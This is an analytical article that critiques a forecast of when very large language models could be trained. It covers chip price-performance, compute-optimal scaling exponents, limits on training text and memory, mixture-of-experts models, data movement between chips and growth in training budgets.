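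Performance per dollar also rises by different amounts from one generation of chips to the next. In early 2023 an H100 gave 27 percent more performance per dollar than an A100, the previous generation. When the GB200 went on sale in late 2024, it gave more than twice as much as the H100 had in early 2023. Nvidia launched the three generations two years apart, in 2020, 2022 and 2024.

A growth rate fitted to a few years depends heavily on which years are used. Epoch found that performance per dollar grew 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024. At that rate it doubles every 12 years, which would put the 10^26 model about 550 years away. From then until the end of 2025 it doubled every year, which would put the model 47 years away. The 1.7-year figure averages over both periods, so it would have been different if the window had started or ended a year earlier.

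The whole window also covers only about a 2.5-fold increase, or 1.3 doublings. The forecast has to extend that trend by 20 doublings for the smallest target and 47 for the largest.

A longer comparison helps because it covers several generations of chips. Epoch calculates that the GB300 of 2025 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and is about 200 times as powerful. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold, doubling every 1.7 years. Using the GB300's 8-bit speed, it doubled every two years. These are only two chips, but the result suggests that Epoch's three-year window wasn't very unusual.

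Going back further also has a disadvantage, because older chips worked differently. The 18-year record of Del Sozzo and colleagues smooths out the steps between generations but includes the one-time move to 16-bit numbers and tensor cores. They doubt that their trends will continue at the same rates, because many of the improvements were short-term solutions that may soon bring diminishing returns.

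### What each rate does to the forecast

The next table applies the formula to four measured doubling times, starting from 10^12 parameters.

| Target size | 1.43 years (16-bit speed) | 1.7 years (performance per dollar, 2026) | 2.5 years (performance per dollar, 2022) | 3.4 years (memory) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 28 years | 34 years | 50 years | 68 years |
| 10^21 | 43 years | 51 years | 75 years | 102 years |
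| 10^26 | 66 years | 79 years | 116 years | 158 years |

Counting from February 2025, the 10^18 model could arrive in 2053 or 2092, and the 10^26 model in 2091 or 2183, depending on the doubling time. Even within Epoch's 90 percent interval for the doubling time of performance per dollar (1.4 to 2.3 years), the wait for the largest model ranges from 65 to 107 years.

The choice between the columns depends mostly on what limits the developer. For a forecast at constant cost, the right measure is price-performance, and the best-supported doubling time is about two years. Nvidia's list prices since 2007 give that figure, and so do Epoch's sales data if the GB300 is rated at its 8-bit speed. At that rate, the three targets are 40, 60 and 93 years away, a third longer than in the Tsinghua forecast. The 1.43-year column suits a developer who buys the same number of chips each time and will pay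 whatever the latest ones cost.

The memory column applies when the number of chips is fixed and the model only has to fit in their memory. Developers usually get around this limit by buying more chips. According to Epoch AI, the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown about fourfold a year, far faster than the bandwidth of any single chip. That growth costs money and has strained the supply of high-bandwidth memory. AI chips used more than 90 percent of the world's output in 2025, and the memory's price jumped in early 2026.

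## Whether model size can double when chip performance doubles

Every date so far assumes that doubling the available computing power also doubles the size of the largest trainable model. *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the Tsinghua paper behind the 70-year forecast, says that each doubling in chip performance lets developers double model size "without too much cost", but gives no argument for this. The assumption holds only if the larger model trains on the same amount of text as the smaller one.

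### Where the compute goes

Training a model that uses all its parameters for every token takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

Of the 6 FLOP, 2 go into the prediction and 4 into calculating the corrections. Corrections take twice as much computation because each multiplication in the prediction leads to two more when training works backwards through the layers. One calculates how the error would change if the layer's inputs were different, which is used to calculate the corrections for the layer before it. The other calculates how the error would change if the layer's parameters were different, which gives the correction.

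Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) popularized this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. It leaves out the computation for comparing tokens with one another, which they found to be small as long as the model's layers are wide enough relative to the length of text it reads at once. For Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. The developers' figure is 5.8 × 10^23, so the formula is about an eighth too low. That error hardly matters when the targets are factors of a million away.

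### The proportional rule and the square-root rule

If the amount of training data (D) stays fixed, compute is proportional to model size (N), so twice the compute can train a model twice the size. The Tsinghua forecast relies on this rule.

Now suppose that a larger model needs proportionally more text, so that D = r × N for some fixed number of tokens per parameter, r. Compute becomes 6 × r × N², and so:

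N = √(C / 6r)

Under the square-root rule, model size grows with the square root of training compute. If the number of training tokens per parameter, r, stays fixed, doubling the size also doubles the tokens, so compute has to quadruple, which takes two doublings in chip performance. The value of r affects how large a model a given budget can train, but not how fast that size grows as compute increases. A hundredfold increase in compute allows a tenfold increase in size whether r is 20 or 200.

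Real scaling might fall somewhere between the two rules. If the best model size grows in proportion to C^a, then:

doubling time of model size = doubling time of compute / a

The exponent a is the share of growth in compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, that goes into a larger model. The rest goes into more text. The value of a is 1 under the proportional rule and 0.5 under the square-root rule. Researchers have been measuring a since 2020, and their estimates changed considerably in the first two years.

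### How much text a model should have

Kaplan and colleagues trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token. Larger models learned more from each token, so the best use of a fixed amount of compute, C, was to train a very large model on fairly little text and stop long before its loss stopped falling. They found that the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27.

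Developers took this approach further than the exponents implied. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3, but was trained on slightly less text (270 billion tokens instead of 300 billion). So for a couple of years the industry more or less followed the proportional rule, increasing model size while keeping the amount of text the same.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that this was a mistake. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the exponent in three ways. First they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and picked out the best one at each level of compute, which gave a = 0.50. Next they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. A model that was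 too small or too large did worse, and the best sizes gave a = 0.49. Finally they fitted a formula to all the results:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little text. Minimizing the total for a fixed amount of compute gives a = β/(α + β), which is 0.46 with the fitted values.

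"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla took about as much compute to train as Gopher, which was four times as large, and did better on a wide range of tasks. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which was nearly eight times as large and, by the 6ND formula, took almost 50 percent more compute to train.

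Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the earlier study's use of the same training schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. Another part came from how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left out those that convert between tokens and the network's internal numbers, which make up most of the total in a very small model. In a table of models in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), size grows 174-fold from the smallest model to the largest if all the parameters count, but about 2,500-fold by Kaplan's method. Kaplan's method therefore makes size seem to account for more of the growth in compute than it does, which pushes the exponent up.

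There was reason to doubt the figure of 0.73 even in 2020. Kaplan and colleagues' study included a separate equation for how much text a model needs to avoid overfitting, which means memorizing its examples instead of learning general patterns. By this equation, a model eight times as large needs about five times as much text, which implies an exponent of about 0.57. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) based its forecast of model sizes on this equation because it seemed more likely to hold for very large models. Later results were much closer to 0.57 than to 0.73.

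Later work has mostly supported an exponent near 0.5. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the 2022 study, notes that other groups have also found that text and size should grow at about the same rate, although one of them found that the best ratio was lower with higher-quality text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that α and β are about equal, at roughly 0.35, so neither term falls faster than the other and the ratio stays nearly constant as budgets grow. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is much less certain, because it requires B to be about 2.85 times A. Doubling B would raise the best ratio to about 145. This wouldn't affect the forecast, which depends on the exponent and not on the ratio.

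Researchers still use the ratio as a default. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) uses 20 tokens per active parameter to train its test models. Companies often use many more, because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a Moonshot AI model with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, or 484 tokens per active parameter.

The next table shows how long the three targets would take with each exponent, keeping the 18-month doubling time for chips.

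| Basis | Exponent | Size doubles every | 10^18 | 10^21 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of text | 1 | 1.5 years | 30 years | 45 years | 70 years |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 2.1 years | 41 years | 61 years | 96 years |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, highest estimate | 0.50 | 3 years | 60 years | 90 years | 140 years |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, lowest estimate | 0.46 | 3.3 years | 65 years | 97 years | 152 years |

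The square-root rule doubles every wait, so the forecast date for the 10^26 model moves from about 2095 to about 2164. If price-performance doubles every two years, which is the best-supported rate for a fixed budget, the waits lengthen further to 80, 120 and 186 years.

The lowest estimate adds only 12 years to the longest wait, but the exponent may keep falling as budgets grow. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best model size grew slightly more slowly at larger budgets. All of these exponents also come from models with at most 16 billion parameters, and the smallest target is more than 60 million times larger than that.

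### Training a larger model on the same text

Developers don't have to follow the square-root rule, which describes the best way to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. A developer could keep the amount of text fixed and build a model with 10^18 parameters by 2055, but it would be hardly any better than a much smaller model.

According to the loss formula, at 20 tokens per parameter and with α and β both at 0.35, the shortage of parameters and the shortage of text contribute equally to the avoidable loss. Making the model a million times larger without adding text would reduce the first contribution to less than a hundredth of what it was and leave the second unchanged, so the avoidable loss would fall by just under half. If the text also grew a million-fold, the avoidable loss would fall by more than 99 percent. These figures extend the formula far beyond the data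 behind it, but it is clear that enlarging the model alone would help much less than enlarging both. Megatron-Turing NLG also had too little training text for its size, though the shortage was smaller.

The target sizes in the Tsinghua forecast make this more serious. Zhan and colleagues estimated them by testing Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and extending the trend in performance. On several tasks, the trend was already bending downwards for the two largest models. They suggested that current data and training techniques were no longer enough for models of that size, and assumed that future researchers would solve the problem and return performance to a straight line. Their target of 10^18 parameters therefore assumes that the model has enough training text, but their 30-year estimate leaves out the compute needed to process that text.

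### Whether there is enough text

At 20 tokens per parameter, the three targets would need far more text than people have ever written. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that about 300 trillion tokens of public text are available for training, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes low-quality text and already allows for training on the same text several times.

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed compared with Epoch AI's estimate |
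|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 2 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 7 percent |
| 10^18 | 2 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^38 | 67,000 times |
| 10^21 | 2 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^44 | 67 million times |
| 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^54 | 6.7 trillion times |

All of this text would be enough to train a model with about 15 trillion parameters. Under the square-root rule and the 18-month doubling time, developers would reach that size in about 12 years. People couldn't write enough new text for the much larger models fast enough. If eight billion people each produced 20,000 tokens a day, they would need about 340 years to supply the model with 10^18 parameters and 34 billion years to supply the one with 10^26.

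Under Kaplan's exponents, a model a million times larger needs only about 166 times as much text. Starting from 20 trillion tokens, that is 3.3 × 10^15 tokens, still eleven times Epoch AI's estimate of the supply.

Training data doesn't have to be human writing. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* suggests using simulations, and AI systems that learn by competing with copies of themselves. Moonshot AI generated some of the data for the later stages of Kimi K2's training. Generating text needn't add much compute. If a model of the same size wrote every token, each would take about 2 FLOP per parameter to generate and 6 to train on, so the total would rise by a third. The exponents don't show whether generated text would teach a model as much as the same amount of new human writing, because researchers measured them on text that people wrote.

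If generated data proves just as useful, the square-root rule applies until models reach the target sizes. If it doesn't, and the supply of text stops growing, developers can still make models larger at the faster proportional rate, but they would gain little from it.

### Memory

Memory is a separate limit. A model with twice as many parameters takes up only twice as much memory, regardless of how much text it was trained on.

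Zhan and colleagues calculate that loading the largest model would take 5 × 10^15 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Together, the chips hold 4 × 10^26 bytes, or 4 bytes per parameter, the size of a 32-bit number. Most developers now store models in fewer bits, which takes less memory, but training requires more. A common set-up uses 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its latest correction, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for two running averages of past corrections.

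| Purpose | Bytes per parameter | H100s for 10^12 | H100s for 10^18 | H100s for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage in 4 bits | 0.5 | 7 | 6.3 million | 6.3 × 10^14 |
| Storage in 16 bits | 2 | 25 | 25 million | 2.5 × 10^15 |
| Storage in 32 bits | 4 | 50 | 50 million | 5 × 10^15 |
| Training | 16 | 200 | 200 million | 2 × 10^16 |

So the published figure is eight times too high for a model stored in 4 bits and four times too low for training one. The error makes little practical difference for the largest model, but a factor of four corresponds to more than six years, because it takes two doublings and memory per chip doubles only about every 3.3 years.

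Memory seemed to limit model size much more than speed did when both followed the proportional rule, but the two limits are closer under the square-root rule. The speed of Nvidia's chips has doubled every 1.43 years, which allows model size to double every 2.9 years, while their memory allows it to double every 3.3 years.

Being able to fit a model in memory can be very different from being able to train it, as BaGuaLu shows. Researchers in China presented this system in 2022 for training mixture-of-experts models on an entire supercomputer, the New Generation Sunway. They reported that it could train a model with 174 trillion parameters, but the speed they reported, just over 10^18 FLOP/s, was for a model with 14.5 trillion. These figures describe the machine's capacity and speed, and don't show that anyone had trained either model to completion.

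At 16 bytes per parameter, 174 trillion parameters need 2.8 million gigabytes of memory, which is within the capacity of the largest supercomputers. But training a model with every parameter active on 20 tokens per parameter would take 3.6 × 10^30 FLOP, or about 115,000 years at the reported speed. A mixture of experts with 1 percent of its parameters active, trained on 20 tokens per active parameter, would still take 11 or 12 years.

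If "trainable" only meant fitting in memory, the Tsinghua forecast should have started from at least 174 trillion parameters instead of one trillion, which would make its dates 11 years earlier. The calculation above shows why 174 trillion would be a poor starting point for forecasting when models can finish training.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models weaken the link between size and compute, because the 6ND formula counts only active parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion total parameters but uses about 13 billion (28 percent) for each token.

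Newer models use a much smaller share of their parameters for each token. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion, or 3.7 percent, are active at a time. Its layers contain 896 experts, and a small network called a router selects 16 of them, or 1.8 percent, for each token. The active share of parameters is higher than the share of experts because some parts of the network run for every token. Training takes about 6.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, and would take 27 times as much if all the parameters were active.

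The memory requirement doesn't fall in the same way. According to Kimi, the Moonshot AI team behind the model, K3 stores its parameters as 4-bit numbers, so they take up about 1.4 terabytes. They would only just fit in the memory of 18 H100s, but Kimi (2026) recommends running the model on at least 64 processors with fast connections between them.

Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. By the 6ND formula, training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A model that used all trillion parameters for each token, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or 40 times as much. The design therefore allowed a trillion-parameter model to be trained with far less compute than the square-root rule suggests.

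Most of the saving from activating only some of a model's parameters is already in the forecast's starting figure. Hoffmann and colleagues noted in 2022 that the largest models with every parameter active had just over 500 billion parameters, while the models they listed with more than a trillion were mixtures of experts. If the share of active parameters stays the same from now on, total size will grow at the same rate as active size, so the one-time increase in size won't shorten the doubling time.

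For total parameters to double whenever compute doubles, the share active for each token would have to keep falling. If active parameters follow the square-root rule, then over the 46.5 doublings to 10^26, total parameters would grow by a factor of 10^14 and active parameters by only 10^7. A model that began with K3's active share of 3.7 percent would end up using one parameter in 270 million for each token.

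Some evidence supports activating a smaller share of a model's parameters. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) summarizes the K2 team's finding that, with compute held fixed, adding experts consistently lowered the loss. The team used 384 experts, compared with 256 in DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model with a similar design. However, the active share rose from 3.1 percent in Moonshot's K2 to 3.7 percent in its K3, because total parameters grew 2.7-fold while active parameters grew 3.25-fold.

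Hoffmann and colleagues cite earlier research in which extra experts helped less as models grew, although they suspected that the research underestimated the benefit because every model was trained on the same number of tokens. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* finds that mixture-of-experts models overfit more than ordinary models when they train repeatedly on the same text. The design saves compute but works less well when text is scarce, and text would become scarce long before a model reached any of the three targets.

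### Moving data between chips

The 6ND formula counts arithmetic and assumes the chips can keep busy. In a large training run, the chips also have to exchange results, because no single chip can hold the model or process all the text. Developers can give copies of the model different text, split the multiplications within a layer across chips, or put different layers or experts on different chips. Each method creates traffic between chips, and using more chips usually increases the traffic per chip.

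*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models how large a three-month training run could become before this traffic slowed it down. With H100 chips, utilization starts to fall at roughly 10^28 FLOP, with a best guess of 2 × 10^28. At 20 tokens per parameter, 2 × 10^28 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 13 trillion parameters, all active. This happens to be close to the size at which the supply of text runs out.

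Beyond that point, developers could add more chips, but each one would spend more time idle. Eventually, adding chips would stop helping, because some steps must happen one after another. A layer can't start until the previous layer has finished, and training can't move on to the next correction until it has applied the last one.

We can estimate this limit from the paper's figures, which assume a model with 100 blocks of layers and a delay of at least 9 microseconds for each multiplication, including the time to send the result. Each block needs two multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, so one correction takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, and about 2.2 billion corrections fit into three months. If the model processes 4 million tokens between corrections, it can process 8.8 × 10^15 tokens in that time, enough to train about 4 × 10^14 parameters. This training would take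 roughly 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

Processing more tokens between corrections (a larger batch) would raise the limit. But it only makes each correction more accurate, and past a certain batch size the extra accuracy stops helping. It is uncertain how quickly that size grows as models get larger, and the paper's results depend heavily on this growth rate. The table converts several of the paper's scenarios into model sizes, assuming 20 tokens per parameter and every parameter active.

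| Scenario | Compute (FLOP) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| H100s with good utilization | 2 × 10^28 | 1.3 × 10^13 |
| H100s at any utilization | 2 × 10^31 | 4 × 10^14 |
| Fast links between all chips and a tenth of the delay, with good utilization | 5 × 10^31 | 6.5 × 10^14 |
| Batches that grow quickly with compute, with good utilization | 3 × 10^33 | 5 × 10^15 |
| Batches that grow much faster than the number of layers, at any utilization | 3 × 10^36 | 1.6 × 10^17 |

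Even the last row falls short of 10^18 parameters, and a run of that size would use more energy than the world consumes in a year, according to the paper's calculations.

Better connections between chips would increase model size less than they increase compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conclude that such connections might allow training runs with at most a hundred times more compute. They also simulate a hypothetical network with fast links between all chips and a tenth of the delay, which allows an increase of over a thousand times, but they call those assumptions perhaps unrealistically optimistic. Under the square-root rule, a hundredfold increase in compute allows only a tenfold increase in model size, to about 130 trillion parameters.

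The authors warn that their estimates could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, and they can't rule out new kinds of network that need fewer sequential steps. They also ignore broken chips, which makes their limits somewhat too generous.

Moore's law does little to reduce delays. A chip that is twice as fast finishes its arithmetic in half the time, but the fixed delay stays the same. The Tsinghua forecast relies on faster chips instead of more of them, which avoids some of the traffic, but the layers and corrections still have to be processed in sequence. With the 9-microsecond delay and the same batch size and number of layers, a model with 10^18 parameters would take about 570 years to train, however fast the chips were. The authors think a tenfold reduction in delay is perhaps the most that engineers could achieve without a major change in technology. That would cut the training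 time to 57 years. To finish in three months, developers would need a further 230-fold speedup, approximately, from larger batches or networks with fewer layers.

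## Whether cost stays constant

The Tsinghua forecast assumes that the largest model costs roughly the same to train however big it becomes, so all the growth has to come from better chips. In recent years, developers have relied much more on increased spending, buying more chips for each new generation of models and running them for longer.

### How much of the growth came from spending

Epoch AI tracks frontier language models, meaning the leading ones of their time, and the chips that train them. Its figures for November 2026 are:

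| Quantity | Growth per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5× | 2.3 |
| Training cost | 3.5× | 1.8 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 0.6 |

Training compute should equal the money spent multiplied by the compute that each dollar buys, so the growth rates of spending and compute per dollar should multiply to about the growth rate of training compute. They do, since 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2. Growth in spending therefore accounts for about three quarters of the doublings in training compute, and growth in compute per dollar accounts for the rest.

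The close match is partly luck, because the rates cover different periods. The compute figure starts in 2020 and the performance-per-dollar figure in 2023, while the dashboard gives no starting year for cost. Epoch's 2022 study of older GPUs found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 1.33× a year. At that rate, the product is 4.6, still within Epoch's 90 percent interval of 4× to 6× for growth in compute, and spending would account for about four fifths of the doublings. These are all outside estimates, and Epoch has little data on closed models since early 2025.

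The training compute of the leading models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Chips improving by 49 percent a year would give an 11-fold increase over six years, so developers had to pay for the remaining factor of about 900. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a database of more than 3,000 models, also attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending.

Cheaper computing hasn't made AI companies spend less. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes this as a case of the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of something when it becomes cheaper that they spend more on it in total.

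If training compute kept doubling every 5.2 months, the proportional rule would put the 10^18 model less than nine years away and the 10^26 model about 20 years away. But a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost 7.6 × 10^19 dollars after 20 years of 3.5-fold annual growth. That is several hundred thousand times the world's current annual economic output, so growth in spending has to slow long before then.

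### What counts as the cost of a training run

A developer still owns its chips when training ends, so the price of the hardware overstates the cost of one run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) instead counts the value that the hardware loses during training. It assumes that a chip loses about 28 percent of its value each year, because newer chips offer better value. At that rate, a chip worth $30,000 at the start of training loses about $1.10 of its value an hour. The estimate also includes servers, networking equipment and electricity.

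The researchers applied this method to 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The cost of the final training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90 percent interval 2.0 to 2.9). As a check, they also multiplied the hours of chip time by cloud rental prices. These costs were about twice as high on average but grew at almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year. When they excluded models trained on Google's own chips, whose production costs they had to estimate, costs grew about threefold a year.

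This method puts the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at $40 million. Buying the hardware would have cost $800 million, or 20 times as much. A company can use the smaller figure to judge whether a model is likely to pay for itself, but it must raise the larger amount before it can start.

Neither figure covers the full cost of developing a model. Cottier and colleagues estimate that experiments and failed attempts bring total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. For the four models they studied in detail, research staff costs, including the value of employees' shares in the company, made up 29 to 49 percent of development costs, and energy made up 2 to 6 percent.

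The study predicted that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) puts the cost of a frontier run in 2026 at roughly $1.5 billion. If both define cost the same way, spending has grown a little faster than the earlier trend, which fits Epoch's newer rate of 3.5× a year.

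### Adding a budget to the formula

To include spending in the forecast, we can write training compute as a product of four terms:

training compute = budget × price-performance × running time × utilization

Here the budget is the amount spent on chips. (If the budget were the rent for the chips instead, it would already depend on running time, and the formula would count the time twice.)

$1 billion buys about 38,000 H100s at $26,000 each. With a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, they would perform 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent utilization. That is just enough to train a model with 10^12 parameters, all active, on 20 tokens per parameter. A budget of $1 billion is therefore a reasonable match for the starting size in the Tsinghua forecast, although it covers only the chips. Cottier and colleagues found that chips made up only 44 percent of the average cost of hardware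 and energy.

Because the four terms multiply, their doublings add up. If the budget doubles once and price-performance doubles twice, compute doubles three times. The Tsinghua forecast in effect allows only price-performance to grow.

Running time and utilization have little room to grow. Raising utilization from 40 percent to 100 percent would double training compute 1.3 times, and extending a run from 100 days to six months would add another 0.9 doublings. Together, these gains equal less than four years of progress in price-performance at 1.7 years per doubling. A speaker on Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* podcast expected training compute to grow more slowly than 5× a year, partly because runs already last several months. Developers could compensate by using more chips, but they would have to wait for new data centers.

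### A budget that rises and then levels off

Suppose a developer's budget starts at $1 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year until it reaches $1 trillion after 5.5 years, then stays there. Price-performance doubles every 1.7 years throughout, and running time and utilization stay the same.

Under the proportional rule, the 10^18 model needs 19.9 doublings in compute. The thousandfold larger budget provides half of these, and better chips have to provide the other half, which takes about 17 years. That includes the first 5.5 years, when the budget is growing, because chips improve during that time too. With a constant budget, the same model would take 34 years.

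Under the square-root rule, the 10^18 model needs 39.9 doublings of compute. The budget still provides only ten of them, which shortens the wait from 68 years to 51.

| Target size | Proportional rule, constant budget | Proportional rule, rising budget | Square-root rule, constant budget | Square-root rule, rising budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 34 years | 17 years | 68 years | 51 years |
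| 10^21 | 51 years | 34 years | 102 years | 85 years |
| 10^26 | 79 years | 62 years | 158 years | 141 years |

The rising budget shortens the wait by 17 years in every row. This reduction equals the hardware doubling time multiplied by the number of times the budget doubles, so it doesn't depend on the target. It halves the shortest wait but cuts the longest by only about a tenth.

The speed at which the budget rises doesn't affect these dates. At 2.4× a year, the budget would take about eight years to reach $1 trillion instead of 5.5, but every model in the table arrives later than that, so the dates would stay the same. The budget's ceiling does matter, though even a large change in it has a modest effect. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* uses $233 billion as an important threshold because it was about 1 percent of US GDP in 2021. A ceiling of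 $233 billion would save 13 years instead of 17, and a ceiling of $10 trillion would save 23.

The budget could also keep growing after it reaches the ceiling. Under the proportional rule, if it grew with the economy at 3 percent a year, the 10^26 model could be trained after 58 years instead of 62.

Compute doubles every five months while the budget is rising, but only every 20 months afterwards. A forecaster who extended the first trend would expect the 10^18 model after eight years instead of 17, and the 10^26 model after 19 years instead of 62.

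### How much further spending can grow

A trillion dollars is a generous ceiling for a single developer, because the whole world is spending roughly that much on AI chips and data centers in 2026. The ceiling would be even less plausible if the budget covered only the value that hardware loses during training. GPT-4's hardware cost 20 times the value it lost during training, and at that ratio the developer would need $20 trillion of equipment.

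A company eventually has to pay for training out of its revenue. Investors can cover any shortfall for a while, as they have for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* cites a December 2025 projection that Anthropic would lose $5.2 billion that year on revenue of $4.5 billion, meaning it would spend more than twice its revenue.

Revenue has since grown enough to support much larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that by the third quarter Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These totals include research and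 running models for customers, so they don't show how quickly the budget for a single training run is growing.

The supply of chips sets another limit. Developers' computing power can grow faster than chip output only while they take a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. It estimates that 12 to 16 million were in operation at the end of 2025, depending on how long buyers took to install new chips.

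| Developer | Estimated computing power, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1 million to 2.5 million |
| Anthropic | at least 1 million |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives the range for Google DeepMind, which is wide because Google divides its chips among DeepMind, customers who rent them, and its other products. Meta's AI laboratory is hard to measure for the same reason. OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world total, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent, and all five laboratories together probably had less than half.

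OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20 percent of the world's total and keep growing fourfold a year while the total triples each year. Their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, their computing power can hardly grow faster than chip output.

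Going from 20 percent of the world's chips to all of them would be a fivefold increase, or 2.3 doublings. That equals about four years of improvement in price-performance, which makes little difference to a forecast that spans decades.

All the chips in the world wouldn't be enough to train even the smallest target, a model with 10^18 parameters. If one developer ran all 16 million H100-equivalents for 100 days at 40 percent utilization, it could perform 5.5 × 10^28 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, this would train a model with about 21 trillion parameters, roughly 1/47,000 of the target. The real figure would be lower if, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect, traffic between chips reduced utilization in a run of that size.

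Once the leading developers have most of the chips, they can keep increasing their computing power fourfold a year only if total chip output grows as fast. With performance per dollar rising 49 percent a year, spending on chips and data centers would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. If that spending started at $1 trillion, almost 1 percent of gross world product, it would exceed today's entire gross world product within about five years.

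Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated the economy. If that happened, a ceiling set as a share of GDP would also rise faster. But slower growth in spending wouldn't stop training. Even if developers bought the same number of chips every year, their stock would keep growing as long as they bought more than they retired.

*Fermi estimate of future training runs* used large government projects to estimate how much a country might spend. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each cost about 1 percent of US GDP a year for a few years. Scaled to the 2020 economy, that is about $60 billion and $140 billion a year. The paper therefore assumed that a single training run in the following 20 to 50 years could cost between $1 billion and $100 billion. At its most optimistic hardware prices, that would buy up to 10^34 FLOP. With 20 tokens per parameter,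 this is enough to train a model with about 9 × 10^15 parameters, less than a hundredth of the smallest target.

### What could make compute more expensive

The calculations above all assume that a dollar buys more compute every year, but for some buyers it bought less in 2026. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30 percent by May. At 1.7 years per doubling, a 30 percent price increase cancels about eight months of progress.

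Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens was growing roughly 10× a year, while the number that the world's chips could produce was growing 3× to 4×. In one deal, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site. If all the money were for Colossus 1, the rent would be $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent, although Epoch suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium. At that price, the trillion-parameter training run in the first example, which cost $83 million at $2 an hour, would cost about $237 million.

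A shortage of memory raised the cost of the chips themselves. According to Matsuoka, contract prices for ordinary computer memory rose about 90 percent between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and continued to rise in the second. The three main suppliers had moved most of their production capacity to high-bandwidth memory for AI chips and to memory for servers. New factories won't add much capacity until 2027 and 2028, and the management of SK hynix, one of the suppliers, has warned that the shortage could last until 2030.

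Memory now accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the cost of an AI chip's parts. If memory prices doubled again and chip makers raised their prices in proportion to the cost of parts, a chip would cost 40 to 50 percent more. That would cancel 10 to 12 months of progress.

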